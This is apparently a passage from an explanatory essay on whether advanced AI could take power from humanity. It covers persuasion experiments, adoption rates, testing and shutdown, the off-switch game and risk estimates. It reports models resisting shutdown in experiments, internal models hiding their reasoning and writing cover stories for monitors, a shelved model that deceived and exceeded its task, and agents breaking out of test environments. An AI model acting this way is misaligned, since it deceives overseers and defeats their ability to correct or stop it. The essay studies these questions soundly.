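If the machines were loyal to their users, people might also ask them how to keep control. Kulveit and colleagues don't think loyalty would be enough. In the insurance example, even an AI loyal to the insurer would recommend dismissing the checkers. Loyal machines could help people negotiate rules that bind all the insurers, but somebody would have to ask for that and get the competitors to agree. Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They make a good case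 that obedient machines don't guarantee human control, but a weaker case that losing it would be irreversible.

### How much people have handed over

Surveys by the polling company Gallup give the best picture of ordinary work. Kemp, in *AI Use at Work Rises*, gives the figures for August 2025, and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page those for August 2026:

| How often US employees use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
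|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 32% |
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 53% |

People can use AI without giving it much control, as when an employee asks a chatbot to shorten an email. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most notice no change in how they collaborate or how much mental effort they put in. In organizations that have introduced AI, only 14% of employees strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done.

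Workers differ widely in how much they use AI. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 55% of workers don't use AI regularly. The 9% who say it saves them at least eight hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved. People with authority also use it more. According to Gallup, 51% of leaders used AI at least a few times a week in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 26% of employees who manage nobody. AI may therefore already influence more decisions than its share of working hours suggests.

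Control over physical machinery is less common but easier to see. Software does the steering and braking in Waymo's driverless cars, which give more than half a million rides a week according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026). In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind describes a trial in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is impressive for a humanoid, but one failure in 25 is far too many for a factory to leave it unattended.

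*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, bears more directly on Pinker's "brain in a vat". The firm gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. So a model that people use for writing and programming can already operate a body, though clumsily and only in simulation, and someone would still have to provide it with a real one.

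### How well AI persuades

A machine with little direct control can still try to persuade people who have more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that political conversations with AI changed people's opinions more than fixed AI-written messages did, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

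*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested AI against people who are good at persuasion, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

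The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Others were professional fundraisers, typically with some 10,000 conversations behind them, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it:

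| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | The AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They did not improve significantly. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters.

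The AI seems to have won by making more claims, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, even when many of the claims were wrong. Participants were hardly any more likely to suspect lies when more of the claims were false. This gives less reason to expect that people will resist a dishonest machine because they can tell when it is lying.

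In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, fundraisers from a firm that had collected money for the charity for seven years raised about 7p more per person, and the AI raised about 21p more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on what people did, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on opinions don't always match effects on actions. The fact-filled conversations that change opinions best seem to be less effective at getting people to act politically.

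The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This fading might not matter to a machine that needed only one favour, but a machine that needed people's support for years would have to keep persuading them.

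In all these experiments, the participants had agreed to the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, let 3,160 people use it for four weeks, and then randomly split them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

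Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from a single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts would amount to 1 and 21 percentage points. The assistant found an opportunity to persuade in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the subject. Users whose habits gave it more opportunities were no more persuaded. The hidden-persuasion group also rated the assistant as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

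This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly change a whole country's politics, but it is less reassuring about an AI agent at work. Velez and colleagues' assistant had to wait for someone to mention money or jobs, whereas a manager who asks an agent how to speed up a project has already given it a chance to recommend more access for itself. The researchers also told their assistant to be restrained and changed only its instructions, so a model trained to persuade might be more persuasive.

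### A prediction that partly failed

These experiments partly test the prediction in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuasion or forecasting. The critic oliviahelens thinks the prediction is already wrong, or soon will be, for both persuasion and forecasting.

This evidence doesn't refute the part about persuasion as worded, because that part was about getting people to act against their own interests. Nobody lost anything by changing their mind about a policy, and giving to charity could cost a participant at most £1. A proper test would have to involve persuading people to do something bad for them, which few ethics committees would allow.

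But the evidence went against the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that trained people were already close to the limit of persuasion, and that a machine's speed rarely matters outside games like chess. In text conversations, the AI was clearly more persuasive than every group of trained people, apparently because it was faster. A human persuader could use AI too, but mostly by copying out its messages, like the chess player who accepts the machine's moves. People may still have the advantage face to face, or with someone who has known them for years, since Hackenburg and colleagues tested only written conversations between strangers.

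Forecasting is harder to judge. Researchers often score a forecast by its squared error, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Suppose that, given everything anyone knows, 70% is the right figure for each of many events. A forecaster who always says 70% will average 0.21, while one who always says 60% will average 0.22. No amount of extra thought can get the average below 0.21. Narayanan and Kapoor think good human teams are already near this limit.

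Better information can lower the limit. If someone could tell that half of those events really had a 95% chance and the other half 45%, their average score would fall to about 0.15. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but think a trained team with fairly simple software can extract nearly everything useful from the available data. An AI might still win by reading much more than a team can. To refute the prediction, it would have to beat such a team on the same questions, not just pundits or lone forecasters. The persuasion results are a reason to be less confident in the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor used much the same argument for their prediction about persuasion.

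### Slow hospitals and fast laboratories

Skeptics can accept that people will hand machines more control and still expect it to take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station because factories had to be redesigned around it. They also looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

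One reason is that failures are harmful and hard to foresee. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use to a doctor who doesn't yet suspect sepsis.

Liability and regulation slow adoption further by making mistakes more expensive. If a court made each wrong decision cost the insurer $100,000 instead of $1,000, the insurer would save money by dismissing the checkers only once the AI got fewer than one claim in 100,000 wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to driverless cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did better than its more aggressive rivals. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This is evidence against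 a simple race to the bottom on safety, at least in an industry whose accidents everyone can see.

AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users, rather than the most cautious, determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals' approval. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. The company withdrew it only briefly, and millions of people went back to asking it factual questions.

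The group also thinks that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter far more than other adopters. A survey found that 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. AI companies can use a new model as soon as it works, with little regulation to stop them.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that access to AI and occasional use of it are poor measures of how much people depend on it. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors said they used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Many of the others used AI for tasks such as transcribing notes. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

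Gallup's figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow in the average workplace, where daily use of AI rose by only six percentage points in a year. But a superintelligence would first gain power in places such as Google DeepMind, where AI already writes most of the production code, though mostly with people directing it. If AI Futures Project is right about which institutions matter, slow adoption by insurers and hospitals would offer little protection.

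People can also take control back. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. The state did this even though Waymo had calculated that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

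The freeway ban was easy to impose because the cars could use other roads and people still knew how to drive. A country would find it harder to withdraw AI from its army while a rival kept using it. To stop using AI, an insurer whose claims staff had left years earlier would first have to find people who still knew how to settle a claim.

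## Whether testing and switching off would prevent disaster

Skeptics expect engineers to find a superintelligence's faults before giving it any control, as they do with other dangerous machinery, so that people never have to take control back from it. If engineers miss a fault, skeptics expect them to switch the machine off.

### Safety as part of engineering

Pinker wrote in Popular Science that AI is like any other technology, in that people develop it in small steps, design it to satisfy many conditions at once, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it. He borrowed Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because they just call it building bridges. Pinker argued that an AI that harms its customers is likewise just a bad product.

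Pinker was blunter in a 2019 letter to the biologist Jerry Coyne, who posted it on the blog Why Evolution Is True. He wrote that no one would build a machine whose only goal was making paperclips, because no complex technology pursues one goal regardless of the consequences. He pointed out that even his food processor has a safety guard. He accused Russell of a "two-step", first imagining an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that we must have safeguards.

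Russell answers that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong and finding ways to prevent it. Food processors, for example, have guards because someone worried that users would cut their fingers. He adds that Chernobyl and Fukushima happened despite our advanced safety culture. The nuclear industry had strong commercial reasons to avoid such accidents. From 1991 to 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate in the years just before Chernobyl.

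The comparison with bridges has another weakness. Engineers can calculate what load a bridge will bear before building it. AI developers have no theory that lets them make similar predictions about their systems, so they have to learn nearly everything about a system's safety by testing it.

### Agar's clumsy agents

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) accepts that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but thinks we can reasonably expect to find out. He compares the problem to making a battery that would take an electric car 600 kilometres on one charge. The best car of 2015 managed 435. Nobody knew how to reach 600, but battery designers could expect to get there by continuing their existing work. By contrast, no existing line of research leads to bringing back a live *Tyrannosaurus* by time machine. Agar thinks progress in AI will likewise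 provide a way to control superintelligence, so delaying that progress would delay the solution too.

Agar's main reason is that the ability to act in the world comes in degrees. IBM's Watson program, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. Agar expected the first machines that act on their own to be similarly clumsy, so that people would notice bad goals early. If a cleaning robot started ramming people, someone would reprogram it. A medical AI that decided to give people cancer would also have to know how they would react when it recommended tobacco and sunbeds. He concluded that we would get plenty of "do overs" and could educate machines morally while they were still inept. He also expected machines to keep one another in check as they became more skilled.

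Some of what Agar expected has held up well. The AI agents of 2026 are clumsy at many ordinary jobs, and people noticed when some of them broke out of testing environments. But Agar also expected programmers to "rewrite any offending lines of code". A trained network has no such lines, and retraining has fixed some faults much better than others.

The battery comparison also leaves out timing. Drivers can wait ten extra years for a better battery, but a delay in finding a method of control could be fatal if the machine that needs it arrives first. Agar gives good reasons to expect that research will teach us more about control, but they don't show that we will learn it in time. His argument therefore depends on how long the clumsy stage lasts, and on whether what engineers learn from clumsy machines still applies to skilled ones.

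### Only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that testing and switching off would not prevent disaster. Engineers usually succeed by failing and trying again, which they can do only if they survive the failures. Developers can experiment on AI systems too weak to overpower humanity, but the first system able to overpower us would differ from those in the most important way, and the methods of control would have to work on it the first time.

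Testing might fail because a test is informative only if a dangerous system would do worse on it than a safe one. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new model has dangerous goals and would try to hide them. If such a model is bad at hiding them and would pass the tests only 10% of the time, while a safe model always passes, then a pass lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 2%. But if a dangerous model would recognize the tests and pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 19%. The tests would then be almost worthless, and the developers might not know it, because they would see a pass in either case.

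A researcher at one of the AI companies told the reporter Madison Mills that models smarter than us would be able to trick us, and that many current safety schemes would then "sort of go out the window". *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) also reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

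A skeptic can reply that there may be no single first attempt. If machines gain power gradually, some will be able to cause serious but limited harm long before any could defeat humanity, and their failures would be warnings. A machine with hidden goals might also be retrained or replaced if it waited until it was sure to win, or caught if it acted earlier. This makes a warning more likely, but people would still have to interpret it correctly and find a remedy that worked on stronger systems.

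How far a test result carries over depends on how the machine behaves in situations it hasn't met before. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They describe new situations in which a machine would almost certainly avoid shutdown if it were equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Thorstad thinks this assumption is absurd. Suppose you come across an unattended albino snake for the first time, and could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. The number of bad options doesn't make you likely to take one, because you already know that stealing is wrong. Models also learn general concepts such as theft, and one that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one.

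Thorstad is right that behaviour in new situations isn't random. But an albino snake differs from a garden snake mainly in colour, which has nothing to do with why people don't steal. Whether anyone can stop a machine could be very relevant to why it behaves well. If an employee has been honest only because the company audits the accounts, years of honesty don't show what the employee will do when the audits end.

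### Competition and haste

The engineering argument also assumes that companies will take the time to test. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, notes that Waymo spent more than a decade teaching its cars to drive before it offered the public a fully driverless service. It began with safety drivers in a marked-off part of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was sunny. Skorburg contrasts this with AI agents, which companies release while their reliability lags far behind their capability. He thinks this unreliability makes a takeover unlikely for now, but he doesn't expect the gap to last forever.

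Competition can lead to the release of a dangerous system even if every company tests its own. Suppose five companies each build a dangerous superintelligence, and each company's tests have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one company releases its system is 41% (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). A company whose tests found the danger would gain little safety by holding back if a rival's tests missed it and the rival went ahead. The company might also persuade itself that the world would be better off if it released its system before the rival did.

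AI executives have begun to ask for joint restraint. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier of AI. According to Mills, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. These appeals cast doubt on the idea that ordinary commercial incentives already produce enough caution, although limits on everybody may also suit the companies already in the lead.

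### Pulling the plug

If testing fails, people might still turn the machine off. Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, writes that "you can just unplug the AI we have now", because it needs electricity, hardware and round-the-clock maintenance from humans. Gyges would start to worry about an AI that could get its own power, spare parts and air-conditioned warehouse with armed guards. Pinker gives the example of the film *2001*, in which an astronaut disables the murderous computer HAL with a screwdriver.

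Russell replies that a superintelligence would already have thought of the off switch and taken steps to protect itself. He writes that saying we can just switch it off is like saying we can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, just by putting stones on the right squares. The machine wouldn't need to fear death to protect itself, since almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on.

Gyges is right about today's hardware, and a machine that depends on human technicians has a strong reason not to harm them yet. But people will switch a machine off only if they know something is wrong and are willing to act. A machine could avoid shutdown by hiding the problem. People might also depend on it too heavily to switch it off.

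Thorstad thinks Russell's argument needs more premises. A machine may have many goals, and staying on could serve one while conflicting with others, such as respect for what people want. For human survival, the case that matters is one where carrying on would cause a catastrophe, which would also ruin many ordinary goals. Thorstad compares the machine to his dog, who isn't perfectly obedient and likes to pick up disgusting things on walks, but who drops them when told to and will not eat him.

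Thorstad shows that resistance to shutdown doesn't follow from having goals alone. A dog, for example, can want something and still give way to its owner. But dogs have been bred for thousands of years to live with people, and they are much weaker than their owners. Whether a superintelligence would resist depends on how much it cares about human wishes compared with its other goals, and developers can't yet measure that.

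Experiments on current models haven't settled whether testing and switching off would prevent disaster. In one that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, two almost always did, but the third, Grok 4, still resisted 72% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

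Thorstad points out that this was one task with nothing at stake, and that the models had reason to think they should finish it. That makes it poor evidence that models want to survive. But Russell said only that a machine would treat shutdown as an obstacle to its task, and some of these models apparently did. Clear instructions are a good remedy when a machine follows them, so the result is less reassuring about a machine that doesn't.

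### The off-switch game

Russell and three colleagues also worked out when a machine would choose to leave its off switch alone (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016, *The Off-Switch Game*). They imagine a robot that is trying to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can take some action at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer, which means telling the human what it plans to do and letting her either allow it or press the switch.

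Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10. If it acts at once, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers to a human who always judges correctly, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot defers because she knows something it doesn't and can prevent a mistake, not because it has any special respect for her authority.

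Real people make mistakes. If the human judges wrongly with probability *e*, she will sometimes stop a good action and sometimes allow a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

Deferring to her is worth more than the 2 the robot gets by ignoring her only while her error rate, *e*, is below 0.4. If she is wrong 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5 and the robot leaves its switch alone, but if she is wrong half the time, deferring is worth only 1 and the robot does better by ignoring her.

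The limit of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. For any probability *p* that the robot gives to the action being good, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. So when the robot leans towards acting, it should defer only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate below which deferring is better |
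|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | None |

A robot that is certain of what a human wants gains nothing by deferring to her, because nothing she says would change its mind. At best, she lets it do what it would have done anyway. If she might be wrong, then by the robot's estimate deferring can only make the result worse. This is the mathematical core of Russell's objection to giving machines fixed goals.

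Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving picture of human error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow an action rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her interruptions are not random, and the second is what it would lose if they were. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is unsure and the human responds sensibly to what is at stake.

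A machine shouldn't always defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. A superintelligence might regard adults the same way. If it understood what we wanted and judged better than we did, ignoring the switch would leave us better off by our own standards. But a machine that was confident and mistaken would ignore the switch just as readily. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Ryan Carey's finding that a machine with wrong assumptions about people's values or rationality can still resist correction in this framework.

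A more basic difficulty is that the game describes a robot that would accept an off switch, but not how to build one. The robot already wants what is best for the human, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that getting a machine to want this is itself a hard, unsolved problem. A person's decision to switch off a paperclip maximizer contains no information about how to make more paperclips. If the machine expected people to switch it off half the time, deferring to them would halve the number of paperclips it could expect to make.

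In the game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that even a well-meaning robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

### The price of an obedient machine

Developers could make a machine less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, so that it defers to people more often. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the machine less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A company racing its competitors would be tempted to sell the more confident version.

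*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a design that doesn't rely on uncertainty. It would give a machine a small set of values about accepting shutdown and correction, instead of trying to capture all of human morality. Its proofs don't remove the ordinary problem of training a network to measure those values accurately.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a machine that compares outcomes only if they take the same amount of time. It would try to do well whether it ran for a short time or a long one, but it wouldn't prefer either, so it would have no reason to resist being switched off. Researchers have trained simple agents to behave almost exactly like this in small grid worlds, where they collect coins and can press a button to prolong the game.

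Thorstad objects that such an agent leaves the length of the game to chance, even if it could achieve far more in a longer one. If a short game offered one coin and a long one offered 100, the agent would collect about 50 on average, while an ordinary agent would prolong the game and collect 100. He calls losses like this a safety tax, and thinks we should find out how common resistance to shutdown is before we accept it. That is sensible for a machine that sorts invoices, but if a machine might be impossible to stop, firm evidence of resistance could come too late.

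### A shelved model and worried staff

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one about staying within its authorized scope and the other about reporting what it had done.

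This is what Pinker said engineers would do. The tests found a fault before customers did, and OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model it had called state of the art. But a newer model had turned out less trustworthy than an older one, so safety doesn't automatically improve with capability. The tests also caught only the deception that the model failed to hide. By November outside groups were already trying a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have fixed the fault, or the new model may only be better at passing the tests, and outsiders have little way to tell which.

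Holding back a release also doesn't prevent harm that a model causes during testing, as happened that summer. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Pinker's rule that engineers test a technology before they use it is harder to apply when testing can harm outsiders.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might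 slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Two dozen anonymous sources who chose to speak can't show what most of the staff at two large companies believe, but they know about models that outside skeptics have never used. Both sides of the argument can cite their account. Employees who object and companies that delay are signs of a working safety culture. But these models are still short of superintelligence, and if specialists already struggle to contain them, we have less reason to expect that they could contain the first one able to overpower us.

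### Rogue machines or careless people

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, thinks the public has drawn the wrong lesson from the year's incidents. In an interview in October, he called the fear that AI systems will come alive, resent their exploitation and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". Lehmann (2026) reports in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* that he compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite. Kaplan considers AI agents "another matter", in Lehmann's words, but would rather people worried about near-term problems such as cybersecurity and product liability.

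Other skeptics explain the incidents in similar terms. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues. Gyges says that so-called rogue AI is AI that someone forgot to turn off or wasn't watching, and that the solution is to make people pay attention, as we do with airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants.

Kaplan is right to dismiss resentful machines, but the main argument for fearing superintelligence doesn't assume that machines will be resentful. Carelessness is a plausible explanation of what went wrong, and it makes the incidents weaker evidence that AI systems want power. But carelessness also weakens the engineering argument, which assumes that the people in charge will be careful. The people who weren't watching these systems worked for leading AI companies and knew that the systems were powerful. Moreover,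 airlines became safe partly because investigators could study one crash after another.

On 3 December, the six companies that signed a White House accord in September agreed to deadlines for carrying it out. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must each set up an internal team to monitor the safety of their models and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026) and has no penalties for missing a deadline.

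Outside auditors have no product to launch, and if all six companies submit to similar checks, each gains less by skipping its own. But the companies will be hiring these auditors, and an audit is limited by what its tests can measure. Outside auditors could therefore do a lot about unwatched agents and skipped evaluations, but much less about a model that can detect when it is being tested.

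## How likely a catastrophe is thought to be, and whether fear helps

How much to spend on testing and outside auditing depends on how likely a catastrophe is. People who argue about this often give a single probability that AI will destroy humanity, which they call p(doom). Most don't show how they arrived at it, but Carlsmith calculated his step by step.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He had in mind systems that beat the best humans at some skill that brings power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They would also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had already happened:

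| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
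| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He put the step about safe systems at only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many faults and wasn't sure how often a system would manage to hide its aims. He was also cautious about the step from a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, to the loss of all human power, because he thought the world might still recover from a disaster of that size.

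Carlsmith considered 5% slightly too low, because a catastrophe could happen without every step in his argument being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. His figure also leaves out people who use obedient AI to do terrible things. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The original estimate was as low as 5% in large part because of doubt that anyone would build such systems by 2070. That doubt is much harder to justify in December 2026, when AI proves famous theorems and companies compete to sell agents. If we set the first two steps to 100% and leave the others unchanged, the estimate rises to about 10%. The remaining uncertainty is about whether people can align and control what they build.

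### Long chains and guessed inputs

One complaint about such calculations is that splitting a claim into many steps lowers the final probability, because people are reluctant to give any step more than about 90%, however likely it is. Six steps at 90% give 53%, and twenty give 12%, so a writer can make almost any prediction look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

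The same method can make doom look likely. If a good future requires six things to go right, and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all six go right is only 26%, which seems to leave a 74% chance of disaster. Carlsmith tried a three-step version of his argument and again got about 5%, but he admitted this was a weak check because he was used to thinking in six steps. He also pointed out that stating a claim in one step can hide how much has to happen for it to come true.

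The other complaint is that the inputs are guesses, so the output is a guess too. Pinker holds this view, and others made the same point in response to the September warnings. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, notes that nobody has ever observed an AI-caused extinction and that no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a percentage makes a claim seem authoritative when there is no data behind it.

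Carlsmith comes close to agreeing. When he put low and high estimates into his calculation, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

Experience won't correct these guesses quickly, either. A weather forecaster who often says "10%" can check whether it rains on about a tenth of those days. But suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 1%. The first thinks survival is 90% likely and the second thinks it is 99% likely, so if humanity survives the decade, that will be little evidence of whose guess was better.

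People who won't give a number are still making an estimate, just a vague one. "A serious risk" could mean 1% or 60%, and calling the scenarios preposterous implies a low probability without saying how low. Carlsmith gave numbers so that other people could see exactly where they disagreed with him, and the numbers are useful for that as long as nobody mistakes them for measurements.

### What researchers say

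Many of the figures quoted in 2026 are at or above 10%. Alexander gives a range of 20% to 33%, and Hubinger estimates more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable", as the science writer Philip Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

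Others think a catastrophe could come very soon. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, said in September that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of a resulting war or release of bioweapons. wennerberg (2026) complains in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that Shlegeris buried this estimate among dry qualifications.

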